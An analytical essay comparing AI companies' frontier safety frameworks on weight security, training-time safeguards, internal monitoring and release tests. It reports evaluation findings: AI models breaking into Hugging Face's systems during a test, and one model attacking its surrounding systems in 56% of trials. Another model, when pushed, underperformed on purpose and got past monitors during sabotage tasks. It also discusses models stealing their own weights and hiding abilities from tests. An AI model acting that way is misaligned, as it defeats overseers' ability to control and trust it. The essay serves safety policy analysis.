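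OpenAI's rule didn't name attackers. In its worked examples, OpenAI chose them by asking who would want the new ability. For persuasion, these included foreign disinformation groups. For a model heading towards Critical risk in cybersecurity, OpenAI referred only to "all newly relevant actors".

An attacker's interest in a model is a sensible starting point, but it is a poor guide to how well that attacker can break in. In its definition of Medium cyber risk, OpenAI gave Russian disinformation groups as an example of low-level attackers, who rely on phishing, purchased tools and other known methods. Defences that stop such a group might not stop an intelligence service, which could want a persuasive model just as much. RAND's scale would put the two in different classes of attacker, and defending against each would require a different level of security.

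OpenAI also considered that a model might steal its own weights. A model that could do this "under current prevailing security" would count as Critical for autonomy. The threshold therefore depends partly on the company's defences, so better security could keep a model below Critical on this criterion without any change to the model. The sample scorecard includes one test in which the model tries to persuade employees to copy the weights to a new location, and another in which it tries to break through the defences around the weights. Both are useful because they test the model against the company's people and systems, which a general test of hacking ability would not.

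### Google DeepMind's five levels

Google DeepMind defined more security levels than the other companies. It numbered them from 0 to 4 and gave rough RAND equivalents for all but the lowest.

| Level | Main controls | Stated RAND equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Status quo | Multi-factor authentication, basic access controls, secure software standards, red-team tests | None given |
| 1: Controlled access | Limited access to the weights of the most valuable models, locked-down storage, separation of development models from those in use | L3 |
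| 2: Lockdown of unilateral access | Nobody outside the core research team can reach the weights alone, except where the business needs it | L3–L4 |
| 3: High-trust developer environments | Developers reach the models only through hardened, tamper-resistant workstations with extra logging | L4 |
| 4: Advanced protection | People generally cannot reach the weights even with a colleague's approval; confidential computing and dedicated hardware | L5 |

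The level 1 entry in Google DeepMind's framework appears as "RAND L3." followed by a superscript 5, which is easy to misread as halfway between RAND's third and fourth levels. The 5 is a footnote number, and the footnote links to RAND's working paper. Google DeepMind could not have used the final report, because its framework came out on 17 May 2024 and RAND announced the report on 30 May, in a newsletter called *One Way to Make AI More Secure* (2024).

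The levels mostly describe how many of the company's own people can reach the weights, and how. At level 1 fewer people have access, at level 2 most of them can no longer act alone, and at level 3 the remaining developers have to work on special machines. At level 4 almost nobody has access. This is a reasonable way to organise the problem, because anyone with access could steal the weights, or an outsider could take over their account. Level 3 is meant to guard against both stolen accounts and theft by developers.

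The equivalents at the lower levels look generous, however. RAND's third level is meant to protect against insiders as well as criminal gangs. Google DeepMind would limit access to the weights at level 1, but it would not restrict people's ability to reach them alone until level 2, so an insider with access at level 1 might be able to steal them without an accomplice. The company described all the equivalents as approximate and didn't explain how it had arrived at them, so they give only a rough idea of which attackers each level would stop.

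### Anthropic's scope in 2024

Of the four texts, Anthropic's 2024 revision described attackers in the most detail, dividing them into two groups. Its ASL-3 Security Standard required Anthropic to be "highly protected" against most attempts to steal weights.

**In scope:**

- hacktivists, criminal hackers and organised cybercrime groups;
- terrorist organisations;
- corporate espionage teams;
- the company's own employees, with one exception;
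- state-sponsored programmes that use broad techniques without singling out a target.

**Out of scope:**

- state-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for example with a new series of linked exploits or by recruiting an insider;
- about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources or backing and can build new attacks from flaws unknown to the software's makers.

Anthropic promised controls against most insider risk but excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" in a footnote. It said it would work on stronger protection while preparing for ASL-4.

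Anthropic called the revised scope a clarification, but it also weakened an earlier promise. In 2023 the company had promised to make theft significantly expensive for states. The revised standard required no particular level of protection against a state that targeted the company directly, though the same defences would probably still make such an attack more expensive.

Anthropic justified excluding these attackers by saying that further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. A model that helps undergraduates may add little for a state that already has expert weapons scientists. But the further testing was a check against the ASL-4 thresholds, which Anthropic had not yet written when it decided to exclude these attackers in October 2024. It added the first of those thresholds in March 2025.

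Anthropic had to satisfy four criteria to show that it met the standard.

**Threat modelling.** The company had to identify what it was protecting, who might attack it and how. It named MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, as an example of good practice. It also had to plan how to revise this analysis over time.

**Security frameworks.** Anthropic had to follow recognised industry standards and extend them where necessary. This covered access to the weights, the origin of the software and hardware it used, and monitoring, including traps for intruders. It expected to need roughly 5–10% of its employees for security or closely related work. Where appropriate, it would also follow existing guidance such as the RAND report.

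The company had to plan how to audit the design and operation of its defences and report the findings to management. It expected the audits to include an independent review of its risk analysis, checks on a sample of its controls, and broad tests by well-known experts who had done well in hacking competitions.

**Third-party environments.** If a partner ran a model on its own systems, Anthropic had to document how the model would still meet the other criteria. Strong security in Anthropic's own offices would be of little use if a thief could steal the same weights from a less secure cloud provider.

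The ASL-2 controls stayed almost the same, except that Anthropic dropped its commitment to guard against distillation and other large-scale attacks. It reasoned that models at that level had not reached a dangerous threshold, so a copy of their abilities would not be dangerous either. It was still concerned about distillation of more capable models.

### Which attackers each company planned for

The four texts can be compared by the strongest attacker that each company undertook to stop.

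| Text | Attackers the security had to deal with | Attackers it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 (ASL-3) | Non-state attackers, with theft made expensive for states | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Those who would want the model's new ability | None named |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Few named directly; the RAND equivalents run from criminals and insiders up to the most capable states | None named, but the company had not chosen a level for any ability |
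| Anthropic, October 2024 (ASL-3) | Non-state attackers, most insiders, and untargeted state campaigns | States that target the company, the same ten or so groups, and highly sophisticated insiders working for a state |

Anthropic made the clearest commitment, partly because it stated explicitly what it excluded. OpenAI's wording could in principle have required protection against the most capable states if they wanted a particular model, but it could also have required much less, and OpenAI's Security team would have decided. Of the three, only Google DeepMind described measures that it matched to RAND's highest level, but in 2024 it had not said when it would use them.

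Anthropic and OpenAI both chose which attackers to stop partly based on who would benefit from the model. Like Google DeepMind's later reasoning about weapons, this does not account for a capable thief passing the weights on to people who could not have stolen them. Anthropic's reason for excluding states that target the company does not address this risk, because it covers only what the model would add to those states' own abilities.

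One reasonable reply is that a state that has stolen a valuable model has good reasons to keep it to itself. Another is that security against the most capable states is extremely difficult, and if Anthropic had required it for every ASL-3 model, it would probably have had to stop training such models for years. Whether the requirement would have justified that pause depends on how likely a leak is after a state has stolen the weights, and Anthropic gave no estimate.

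### Insiders and the change of May 2025

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic published version 2.2 of its policy. It kept the October 2024 lists of attackers in and out of scope, as well as the four criteria. Anthropic changed only the footnote on "internal employees", but this footnote determines which employees the standard covers.

| | October 2024 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Insider risk that the controls should reduce | Most insider risk | Basic insider risk |
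| Insiders out of scope | Highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state | Sophisticated insiders, and any insider compromised by a state |
| Meaning of "sophisticated" | Not defined | Having lasting access to systems that process the weights, or being able to request temporary access |

The earlier wording excluded insiders from the standard only if they were both highly sophisticated and working for a state. Version 2.2 excludes insiders who meet either condition. It also defines "sophisticated" by access rather than skill, so an ordinary engineer who can request a few hours on a system that processes weights counts as a sophisticated insider, even without knowing anything about hacking. The insiders still covered are employees without such access, who would find it hardest to steal the weights.

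The timing also invites criticism. Eight days after relaxing the requirement, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the ASL-3 safeguards. This gives outsiders reason to wonder whether the company could have met the original requirement. The timing doesn't show that the change was wrong, but it makes the reasons for it more important.

Anthropic gave a separate reason for each of the two thresholds that required ASL-3 security. For the threshold on help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it worried that large numbers of people would use a model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats a model's refusals across many requests, was more likely to cause this than theft. It also thought employees did not significantly affect the risk, because relatively few of them would be able to steal the weights.

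The argument about jailbreaks has some force, because anyone on the internet can look for one, while an employee who steals weights risks prison and has to get past the company's remaining controls. But a single employee could publish the weights and give everyone access, so the small number of possible thieves is weaker evidence than it seems. A leak is also permanent, whereas the company can patch a jailbreak it knows about. To show that insiders hardly matter, Anthropic would need to show that a leak is unlikely enough to outweigh the greater and more lasting damage it would do.

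For models that can fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, Anthropic was mainly worried that the model might sabotage the company from within, which requires no theft. But a rival or a hostile government could also use a stolen model to speed up its own research. Anthropic had named this danger in its 2023 sketch of ASL-4, which described a model whose weights would massively boost a malicious AI programme. Version 2.2 requires the stronger ASL-4 security, against theft by states, once a model can dramatically accelerate AI progress. So Anthropic was still concerned about this danger but expected it to become serious only with more capable models.

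The new footnote also leaves unclear whether the standard covers a criminal gang that bribes an engineer with access to the weights, since the gang is in scope but the engineer is not. RAND put criminal gangs and insiders in the same class, so a company at SL3 should be able to deal with both. The summary at the front of version 2.2 still describes the standard as a high level of protection against non-state attackers, a term that would ordinarily include an engineer who steals the weights for money without help from any government.

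## Safeguards owed during training and internal use

A model can become dangerous long before its developer releases it. Its abilities grow during training, and the company's staff usually work with it before any customer does. Someone could steal its weights before training ends, and a model with access to the company's computers could do harm there. All four texts therefore required some protection before release, but they set different deadlines for it and differed on whether a company's own use of a model counted as deployment.

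### Security before the dangerous level

In 2023 Anthropic promised to have the ASL-3 containment measures in place before it first trained an ASL-3 model, by which it meant continuing to train a model that had triggered the ASL-3 warning tests. Because the tests included a safety margin, the stronger security was due before the model was dangerous. If the measures were ready, Anthropic could continue training after activating them; otherwise it had to pause.

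The ASL-3 standard applied if a model was dangerous at any stage of its training. A model that has finished pretraining, the long first phase in which it acquires most of its knowledge, has not yet learned to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic therefore had to decide which safeguards a model needed before its training was complete. But unfinished models are hard to test. They may do badly on tests only because they haven't been through the later stages of training, and their abilities may not grow in step with the computation spent on them. Anthropic committed to fine-tuning and testing models partway through training, and relied on its safety margin to cover what the tests missed.

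Two other containment measures had the same deadline. One was the need-to-know limit on training methods, which makes sense at this stage because the methods exist before the model's weights do. The other was to define ASL-4 and design warning tests for it. Without these, a company that had just prepared for one level could unknowingly train a model that reached the next. Anthropic expected the tests to be difficult to design because a model with unintended aims might recognise a test and hide its abilities. It also thought it could be hard to predict what many models could do together.

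Google DeepMind set its deadline at nearly the same point. It would not let a model reach a CCL without appropriate security, and it relied on early-warning tests to give it time to prepare. But its 2024 framework did not require the company to restrict knowledge of training methods or to define a higher level before continuing.

### Anthropic's later deadline in 2024

Anthropic's revised policy still limited training, though this is not obvious at first. The introduction restated the promise not to "train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, and section 4 allowed "deploying and training" models above a threshold once Anthropic had met the ASL-3 requirements. But the summary of outcomes in section 6 set conditions only for when Anthropic could "deploy or store" a model. Under a rule at the end of that section, once a model required the ASL-3 Security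 Standard, Anthropic could not train any model of equal or greater capability until the standard was in place. To enforce this, it would compare models in pretraining with the one that had crossed the threshold.

The duty still applied to training, but only after Anthropic had decided that some model required the stronger security. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic would have had to stop training the first model to cross a threshold when it reached the warning level, if security wasn't ready. Under the revision, a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of other improvements prompted a full assessment, which Anthropic aimed to finish within about a month. Anthropic had to upgrade its security only if it then couldn't show that the model was far enough from the threshold. It could have finished training the model by then, so the limit would mainly affect later models.

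The gap may be small in practice. Anthropic's assessment must allow for improvements that someone might make to the model in the following months, including after a theft. If a model is just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer may also allow less than the usual fourfold increase until the ASL-3 safeguards are ready. A cautious officer could therefore protect a model about as early as the 2023 policy did. But this extra limit is left to one person's discretion, whereas the 2023 policy made the stop automatic.

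The revision also contains a small contradiction. Section 4 allows further training only if a follow-up assessment finds that the model doesn't need ASL-4 safeguards. But under a footnote in section 6, the ASL-3 Security Standard alone is enough to continue training. Where the policy is unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic follows the judgment of the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive.

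The clearest deadline for the follow-up assessment is before deployment, so Anthropic no longer clearly had to define ASL-4 before training its first ASL-3 model. It met the new deadline by adding its first ASL-4 threshold in March 2025, two months before it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. The release date doesn't show whether this would also have met the old deadline, because that depends on when the model's training passed the warning level.

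### OpenAI's limit on development

OpenAI's 2023 framework limited development, which OpenAI defined broadly as the whole range of activities that enhance the technology. If a model's risk before safeguards were applied reached Critical, or was forecast to, OpenAI had to have safeguards that would bring the risk back to High ready by the time the model reached that level. This deadline was as early as Anthropic's, but it applied to a much more dangerous model.

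The limit did not apply to "safety-enhancing development". OpenAI would focus on solving the safety problems and return to improving the model's capabilities only when it could reasonably assure itself that this was safe. Some exception is necessary, since a complete ban would also stop work that might make the model safe. But the same training can improve both safety and capabilities. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful. OpenAI gave no test for distinguishing safety work from capabilities work. thezvi complained that the framework as a whole depends on the company honouring its spirit rather than gaming its metrics, and this complaint applies well to the exception.

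OpenAI also asked for dependable evidence during training that a Critical model would not start Critical tasks unless instructed to. It had reason to ask, because it thought a model with Critical cyber abilities could be used to hack the company's own infrastructure. It did not say what evidence would be dependable. The tests in the sample scorecard mostly measure what a model can do, which is poor evidence of what it will do unprompted.

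OpenAI illustrated the rule with an imaginary case. Its staff discover a much more effective way of prompting models, and new estimates suggest that a model in training will reach Critical in cybersecurity within six months. They ask for an urgent decision, and the Safety Advisory Group, a panel that the company's leadership appoints, accepts the forecast, as does the chief executive. OpenAI must then stop training until its safeguards can hold the post-mitigation score at High. Staff test the model every month with and without safeguards and conclude that the safeguards are sufficient. An outside auditor, if OpenAI can find a qualified one, confirms this before the company does the work that would take the model to Critical.

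The example is stricter than the rule, which would have let OpenAI keep training for six months while it prepared. In the example, the staff and the auditor approve the safeguards while the model is still below Critical, so their tests can't show that the safeguards will hold once the model is more capable.

### What could lower a model's score during training

Few safeguards seem able to lower the post-mitigation score of a model still in training. OpenAI's examples included limiting release to trusted users and alerting distribution partners, but an unreleased model has no customers or distributors. Tighter compartmentalisation within the company would reduce the number of people with access to the model, but the model would do just as well on a test of its hacking ability. The main exception is the model's ability to steal its own weights, which depends partly on the company's defences.

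Another example was removing dangerous material from the training data. This can reduce the model's underlying ability, but only if the company does it before the model learns the material. The pre-mitigation score would then be lower too, and the model might never count as Critical.

The remaining safeguard is refusals, and their effect on the score depends on how OpenAI tests them. In the framework, OpenAI promised to look for the "worst known case" even with safeguards in place. According to *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a December 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, this meant fine-tuning a model for dangerous abilities and then testing it with and without safeguards. If so, the fine-tuning might remove most of the refusals, so they would barely lower the score. If testers left the refusals intact, the score could fall a lot, but it would be a poor measure of the danger from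 developers who can retrain the model whenever they like.

The most useful protections during training are probably isolated computers, limits on tools and close monitoring, and a test of the model alone would miss them. OpenAI's procedure was to run the same tests on another version of the model, though OpenAI may have intended a broader judgment, since the sample scorecard also describes the post-mitigation score as an overall level of risk. The limit on development could have been almost impossible to satisfy or very easy, depending on the interpretation.

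### Use inside the company

OpenAI defined deployment as releasing a technology for external impact, so its rule that a model must score Medium or lower before deployment did not cover internal use. Staff could use a model that still scored High after safeguards. This was a particular problem for autonomy, because a High model could do open-ended AI research on OpenAI's own code, which would immediately speed up research inside the company. The framework required OpenAI to protect such a model from theft but did not limit how many copies the company could run.

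Three months earlier, Anthropic had taken the opposite approach. Its ASL-3 deployment measures applied whenever an ASL-3 model produced output, inside or outside the company. Anthropic had to keep the inputs and outputs from all internal use, including those it used for training, for at least 30 days. It also had to monitor these logs for harmful use and for unexpected attempts by a model to act in the real world, and respond promptly to any alarm. None of the other three texts set a minimum period for keeping records of internal use.

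The boundary between training and use was not always clear. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model produces answers and the training process rewards the better ones, so the model is in use while it is being trained. Taken literally, the policy would have required Anthropic to pass its red-teaming before the model produced any outputs, which is impossible because experts can't red-team a model that produces nothing. Anthropic presumably meant that logging and monitoring should start immediately and red-teaming should come before wider use, though it didn't say so.

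In 2024 Anthropic's Deployment Standard still covered employees as users. But the ASL-3 version mentioned only "any necessary retention of logs", without specifying how long to keep them, and its red-teaming requirement concerned generally accessible systems, so it would probably not cover a private research tool. Since the threshold for automated AI research did not require the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, a model could be extremely useful to Anthropic's own researchers with only the ASL-2 deployment safeguards and, probably, an argument about the model's goals.

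Google DeepMind dealt with internal use in its two highest deployment levels. Level 2 included some protection against improper internal access, such as automatic monitoring and logging of large-scale internal deployments. Level 3 allowed only highly restricted and monitored internal use, but Google DeepMind considered the technical means of reaching that level an open research problem. Since it had not said which CCLs required either level, it had not committed to monitoring its staff's use of any particular model.

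### OpenAI's Critical rule in 2025

OpenAI dropped the post-mitigation score in version 2 of its framework, published in April 2025. It also stated that reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability, which resolves much of the difficulty with testing a model in training. If a model reached the Critical threshold in any of the three remaining categories, OpenAI would now "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard. Those safeguards had to sufficiently minimise the risk during development, even if OpenAI did not plan to release the model.

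The new rule made stopping the default, with no stated exception for safety work. But OpenAI could end the halt by writing a standard and judging that its safeguards met it. The Safety Advisory Group would advise on whether the safeguards were sufficient, and the company's leadership would decide. OpenAI had no Critical model at the time and expected to update the framework before reaching that level.

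Version 2 also covered more internal use. Its tests applied to agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) that substantially advanced the frontier, even if only OpenAI's staff used them. A model rated High in cybersecurity needed safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use, because OpenAI thought such a model might get past the sandboxes (isolated test environments) and monitoring that the company uses to track every other risk. For a model rated High in AI self-improvement, the equivalent rule required only security controls. The gap for AI research therefore largely remained, although OpenAI might also ask for a report on misalignment if the model could carry out long tasks without human direction.

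OpenAI later wrote a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European law. It mainly covers released models, and it applies to internal use only in some cases, where a model might evade oversight. The section on mitigations forbids deployment if the remaining risk is too high, but it does not mention halting training. OpenAI's promise to stop developing a Critical model comes from its voluntary framework.

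### Astra, the first Critical model

OpenAI first had to apply its Critical rule in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, an unreleased model. Earlier that summer, other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Astra wasn't involved, but the incident had already led OpenAI to interrupt some of its training.

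| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face incident | Paused certain frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls |
| 7 August | Paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements |
| 18 August | Kept its largest planned RL run on hold, along with many other Astra workloads |
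| 28 August | Restarted the large RL run |
| 1 September | Designated Astra its first Critical model, while still holding back some smaller experimental runs |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI described the new controls in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and its largest RL runs, but from 7 August it monitored all use of Astra with tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, OpenAI expects them to stop the activity. These controls go well beyond keeping logs for 30 days. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it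 covered.

Whether the 2023 framework would have restricted Astra's development depends first on whether the model would have counted as Critical. The original definition required a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in *all* software, while version 2 refers to *many* well-defended critical systems. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reported that the model had broken out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. This is strong evidence that Astra met the newer definition, but it falls well short of all software. Under both versions, a model also counts as Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given a general goal. OpenAI did not say whether Astra met this condition, and its summary paraphrases only the first one. Under the 2023 wording, Astra might therefore have scored only High before safeguards, which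 would not have limited further development.

If Astra did count as Critical, OpenAI was probably late with its safeguards, which were due by the time the model reached that level. The hypothetical case had assumed six months' warning, but in August OpenAI reached its conclusion after a few days of evaluations, and some of its work with Astra did not yet meet the new security requirements. OpenAI may already have had enough protection to reduce the risk to High, but it published no post-mitigation score to show whether it did.

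The 2023 rule would also have stopped all work to improve Astra's capabilities until the score was low enough. OpenAI instead stopped particular activities and let others continue if they met the new requirements. It did move safety and alignment work into the more secure environments first, which fits the old exception for such work. In the hypothetical case, an outside auditor approved the safeguards before development continued. OpenAI mentioned no such audit when it announced that it had restarted the large run, although it had said it would test the model with government agencies and safety organisations.

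The 2025 wording was stricter still, at least on its face, because it required a halt to development until OpenAI had specified a Critical standard. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, and described this as what the framework required. OpenAI could argue that its new security requirements were the Critical standard, and that it had not yet confirmed Astra's rating. The second argument is weaker, because the rule on extra safeguards during development also covered models that OpenAI merely expected to become Critical. OpenAI had also expected to revise the framework before any model reached this level, but it was still doing so on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

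OpenAI came closest to the 2023 wording in its evidence of alignment. It took the hardest tasks from the test involved in the Hugging Face incident and gave models the chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried this in 56% of tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, but Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* of Astra (2026) reports that monitors also flagged Astra about half as often as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

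These results are encouraging, but they come from simulations. According to the same overview, Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When researchers pushed it to evade detection, it could deliberately underperform on tests without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes got past them while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI emphasised that it had mostly told the model to behave this way, but still concluded that it needed ways to check a model's alignment that do not depend on reading its reasoning.

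## Conditions for releasing a model

Once a company offers a model to the public, attackers can try to misuse it through an ordinary account, without stealing it. Deployment safeguards have to stop the few users who want help causing a catastrophe without making the model useless to everyone else. All four texts called for stronger deployment safeguards before the release of a sufficiently dangerous model, but the companies differed on how to show that the safeguards worked.

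### Anthropic's expert test in 2023

An ASL-3 model first had to have the ASL-2 safeguards. Anthropic already trained its models to refuse harmful requests, banned catastrophic uses in its terms, and ran a classifier, a separate model that screens prompts and answers for harmful content. It also published a description of each significant model's abilities and limits, and gave users a way to report dangerous outputs.

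The main addition at ASL-3 was a red-teaming test. World-class experts, working with skilled prompt writers, would attack the complete system, and the model would pass only if they failed to get information that significantly enables catastrophic misuse. The topics had to include extreme CBRN risks and cybersecurity. Anthropic expected the test to take at least many dozens of hours per topic, and it wanted specialists in these threats rather than students or people with general expertise. It also considered controlled experiments comparing how well groups of people about as skilled as real attackers performed a task with or without the model.

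Unlike the tests for the capability threshold, this test left refusals and misuse detection switched on. A model could contain the knowledge needed to make a weapon and still pass if the experts couldn't extract it. Anthropic would judge the answers by their sophistication, accuracy, usefulness, detail and frequency, so an occasional vague disclosure would not necessarily have counted as a failure.

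Dozens of hours is a serious test, but the public can spend far longer. Suppose a million people use a model and one in ten thousand spends an hour a week trying to break its safeguards. Together they put in 100 hours in the first week, and they can share whatever works. The experts would be much better at judging whether an answer is dangerous, but they could easily miss a trick that a patient amateur finds later.

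Anthropic therefore planned for attacks that succeeded. It would use classifiers or similar tools to detect attempts at catastrophic misuse by users or customers, and in the most serious cases it would work with law enforcement or national security authorities. It also required at least 30 days of records to help in an emergency, although customers could keep them in their own cloud accounts and Anthropic might exempt some low-risk uses. Building a biological weapon might take many months, so 30 days of records might cover only the end of the project.

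Anthropic also promised to promptly fix newly discovered flaws that could enable a catastrophe, for example within half the time in which the harm could realistically occur. By that standard, it would have five weeks to fix a jailbreak that could lead to an attack in ten weeks, and twelve hours to fix one that could help someone disable a power grid within a day. Anthropic would start counting when someone informed it of the flaw, which is a weakness because an attacker might have found it weeks earlier. A patch also wouldn't remove instructions that the attacker had already saved.

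The safeguards block knowledge that some legitimate work needs, and Anthropic gave the example of cancer research that depends on potentially harmful biology. In limited cases, it would give a small group of vetted researchers access to such abilities if their organisations had strong security and internal controls and the beneficial use couldn't be separated from the dangerous ability. Anthropic would also contractually require companies that distributed its models to accept the same or similar safety measures. It would share red-teaming results and news of serious threats with other AI companies, where security and the law allowed, since a jailbreak for one company's model may work on another's.

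### Fine-tuning and published weights

The experts had to test every form of access that Anthropic planned to offer. If customers would be able to fine-tune the model on their own data, or download the weights and run it themselves, the experts could use that access in their attack, and their tests still had to reveal no practically important catastrophic misuse.

Anthropic doubted that a model with published weights could pass the experts' testing. The experts could retrain a downloaded copy, just as a thief could retrain a stolen one. Anthropic thought this would cheaply remove the model's refusals, so that it would give them dangerous help.

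The other safeguards wouldn't help, since Anthropic couldn't monitor a copy outside its control or force whoever held it to install a patch. METR wrote in its comparison of the frameworks that deployment safeguards work only while the developer keeps the weights securely in its possession.

Fine-tuning through the company's own service is easier to control. At ASL-2, Anthropic already promised to filter customers' training data for harmful material and to check automatically that the fine-tuned model had not become less safe. Anthropic expressed doubt only about "unmoderated" fine-tuning, and in 2024 it narrowed that doubt to unmoderated access for untrusted users.

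Anthropic wrote that passing "may be difficult or impossible", which is not an outright ban. A model might pass if it reached ASL-3 only through the replication tasks and knew little about weapons, because experts might fail to get catastrophic help from it even after retraining. But a model good enough at computing to succeed at those tasks would probably also be useful for cyberattacks. A model might also pass if its safeguards survived retraining. METR cited 2024 research on tamper-resistant safeguards for open models, but Anthropic repeated its doubt that October.

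OpenAI's 2023 framework had no separate rule for published weights, but it defined deployment broadly enough to include publishing them, so the ordinary release limit would presumably have applied. Under the more explicit April 2025 version, releasing weights, like introducing fine-tuning, can require new reports on the model's abilities and safeguards. OpenAI also says testers should adapt their methods if it plans to publish the weights, for example by fine-tuning the model.

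### Anthropic's seven criteria in 2024

The revised ASL-3 Deployment Standard required safeguards that made Anthropic "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". To show this, Anthropic had to meet seven criteria, most of which built on parts of the 2023 policy.

| Criterion | What Anthropic must show | Closest measure in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | It has mapped the ways in which attackers could catastrophically misuse the system, and will revise the map | Threat models for the capability tests |
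| Defence in depth | Several layers of safeguards, each designed to catch what gets past the others | Classifiers in addition to refusals |
| Red-teaming | Realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get seriously dangerous help consistently | Expert red-teaming |
| Rapid remediation | It will find and fix breaches before they meaningfully help an attacker | Prompt fixes, for example in half the time harm would take |
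| Monitoring | It has decided in advance what evidence would show that the risk is acceptable, and will review the system regularly | Automated detection and 30-day records |
| Trusted users | Other controls give equal assurance when some users get a version with weaker safeguards | Tiered access |
| Third-party environments | The model meets the other criteria on partners' systems too | Contracts with distributors |

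The criteria depend on one another more than the 2023 measures did. Anthropic deliberately did not set a number of hours or a pass mark for red-teaming, because a sensible pass mark depends partly on how well the company monitors the system and how fast it responds to jailbreaks. If it can detect a new jailbreak within an hour and block it within a day, it can tolerate more jailbreaks than if it learns about them from the news. Security usually works this way in other fields, and this approach is more realistic than expecting one test to find every flaw. But it makes a failure harder to identify, since Anthropic can answer a bad red-teaming result by pointing to good monitoring.

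The standard for red-teaming also became easier to meet. In 2023, it required that expert red-teamers fail to get help that "significantly enables" catastrophic misuse. In 2024, it had to be highly unlikely that attackers could "consistently" get help that "greatly increases" their ability to cause catastrophic harm. The 2023 test already took frequency into account, so the change is smaller than the new wording suggests. But a model that could be jailbroken one time in five might have failed the 2023 test and passed the 2024 one.

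Anthropic's first policy excluded other companies' models from the comparison it used for the capability threshold. The 2024 release test, which measures the help an attacker gets "relative to other available tools", has no such exclusion. Read literally, the test would let Anthropic weaken its safeguards if a competitor released an equally dangerous model without any, because Anthropic's model would then give attackers little additional help.

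The new test was also narrower. In 2023 the experts had to examine both CBRN and cyber risks, whichever ability had brought the model to ASL-3. In 2024 they had to consider only "the capability in question", and only the CBRN weapons threshold required this standard. For powerful cyber abilities, Anthropic promised to consider tiered access or a gradual release. The seven criteria also omit the earlier promise to share vulnerabilities with other companies.

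Anthropic's staff had to argue in a Safeguards Report that the system met all seven. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would decide whether it did. If they chose to release the model, they had to share the decision and the report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before releasing it, and reapprove the safeguards at least once a year. Anthropic would ask outside experts for comments, but mainly to improve later assessments. It expected to ask them before deciding only on high-stakes questions, which would surely include the release of a first ASL-3 model.

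### OpenAI's Medium limit

OpenAI's first framework used a score instead of a list of criteria. The company could release a model only if its risk scored Medium or lower after safeguards.

A model rated Medium could still be quite capable. In persuasion, it could write something as convincing as an op-ed in a reputable newspaper, or be as persuasive as an ordinary person in a one-to-one conversation. OpenAI compared the effect on politics, marketing or scams to hiring a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce. A model rated High could dramatically affect elections.

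OpenAI's persuasion example describes how a model rated High might be released to the public. The Preparedness team tests the model and reports its score. The chair of the Safety Advisory Group accepts the evidence, which blocks the model's release without safeguards. The team consults colleagues and proposes safeguards, the advisory group agrees, and the company's leadership approves the plan. The board receives the documents and could overrule the decision, but doesn't. Staff keep testing the model with and without safeguards for the rest of its development, and the safeguards keep the score at Medium. An outside auditor confirms this, if OpenAI can find a qualified one, and the company approves the release.

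OpenAI did not say which safeguards had lowered the score. One option is to make the model less persuasive. In the sample scorecard, safeguards reduce another model's writing from the level of a typical human author to that of a low-quality article. Making the model less persuasive would reduce the risk, but also make it worse at honest work such as writing a charity appeal. Refusing political requests would interfere less with honest work, but the model's persuasive skill could still help with a nonpolitical scam.

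In a note to the release rule, OpenAI offered a third option, restricting deployment to trusted parties. This fits badly with its own definitions. The persuasion levels describe how convincing the model's writing is, and limiting who can use the model doesn't make its writing less convincing. OpenAI also couldn't detect the restriction's effect by rerunning its evaluations, because restricting access doesn't change the model.

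The note makes sense only if the post-mitigation score is read broadly, as a judgment about the whole situation, including who had access. The sample scorecard's persuasion section gives this reading some support, because it includes the share of users who turn to the model for political persuasion. But OpenAI could collect that figure only after releasing the model, too late to use it in deciding whether to allow the release.

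On this reading, the rule was also partly circular. Giving a model to a few trusted customers is still a release, so OpenAI needed a Medium score first, but it could get that score by limiting the release to those customers. In effect, the rule prevented only the general release of a High model.

Limiting access to trusted users may be a reasonable policy. OpenAI worried about persuasion partly because a model could produce convincing content at almost no cost, and fewer users would probably produce less of it. But it is hard to decide whom to trust. A national government or a large political party would pass most identity checks, and would have more use than almost anyone for a model that can swing an election. Anthropic's 2023 rule on tiered access at least required a beneficial purpose and sufficient oversight, whereas OpenAI's note set no conditions.

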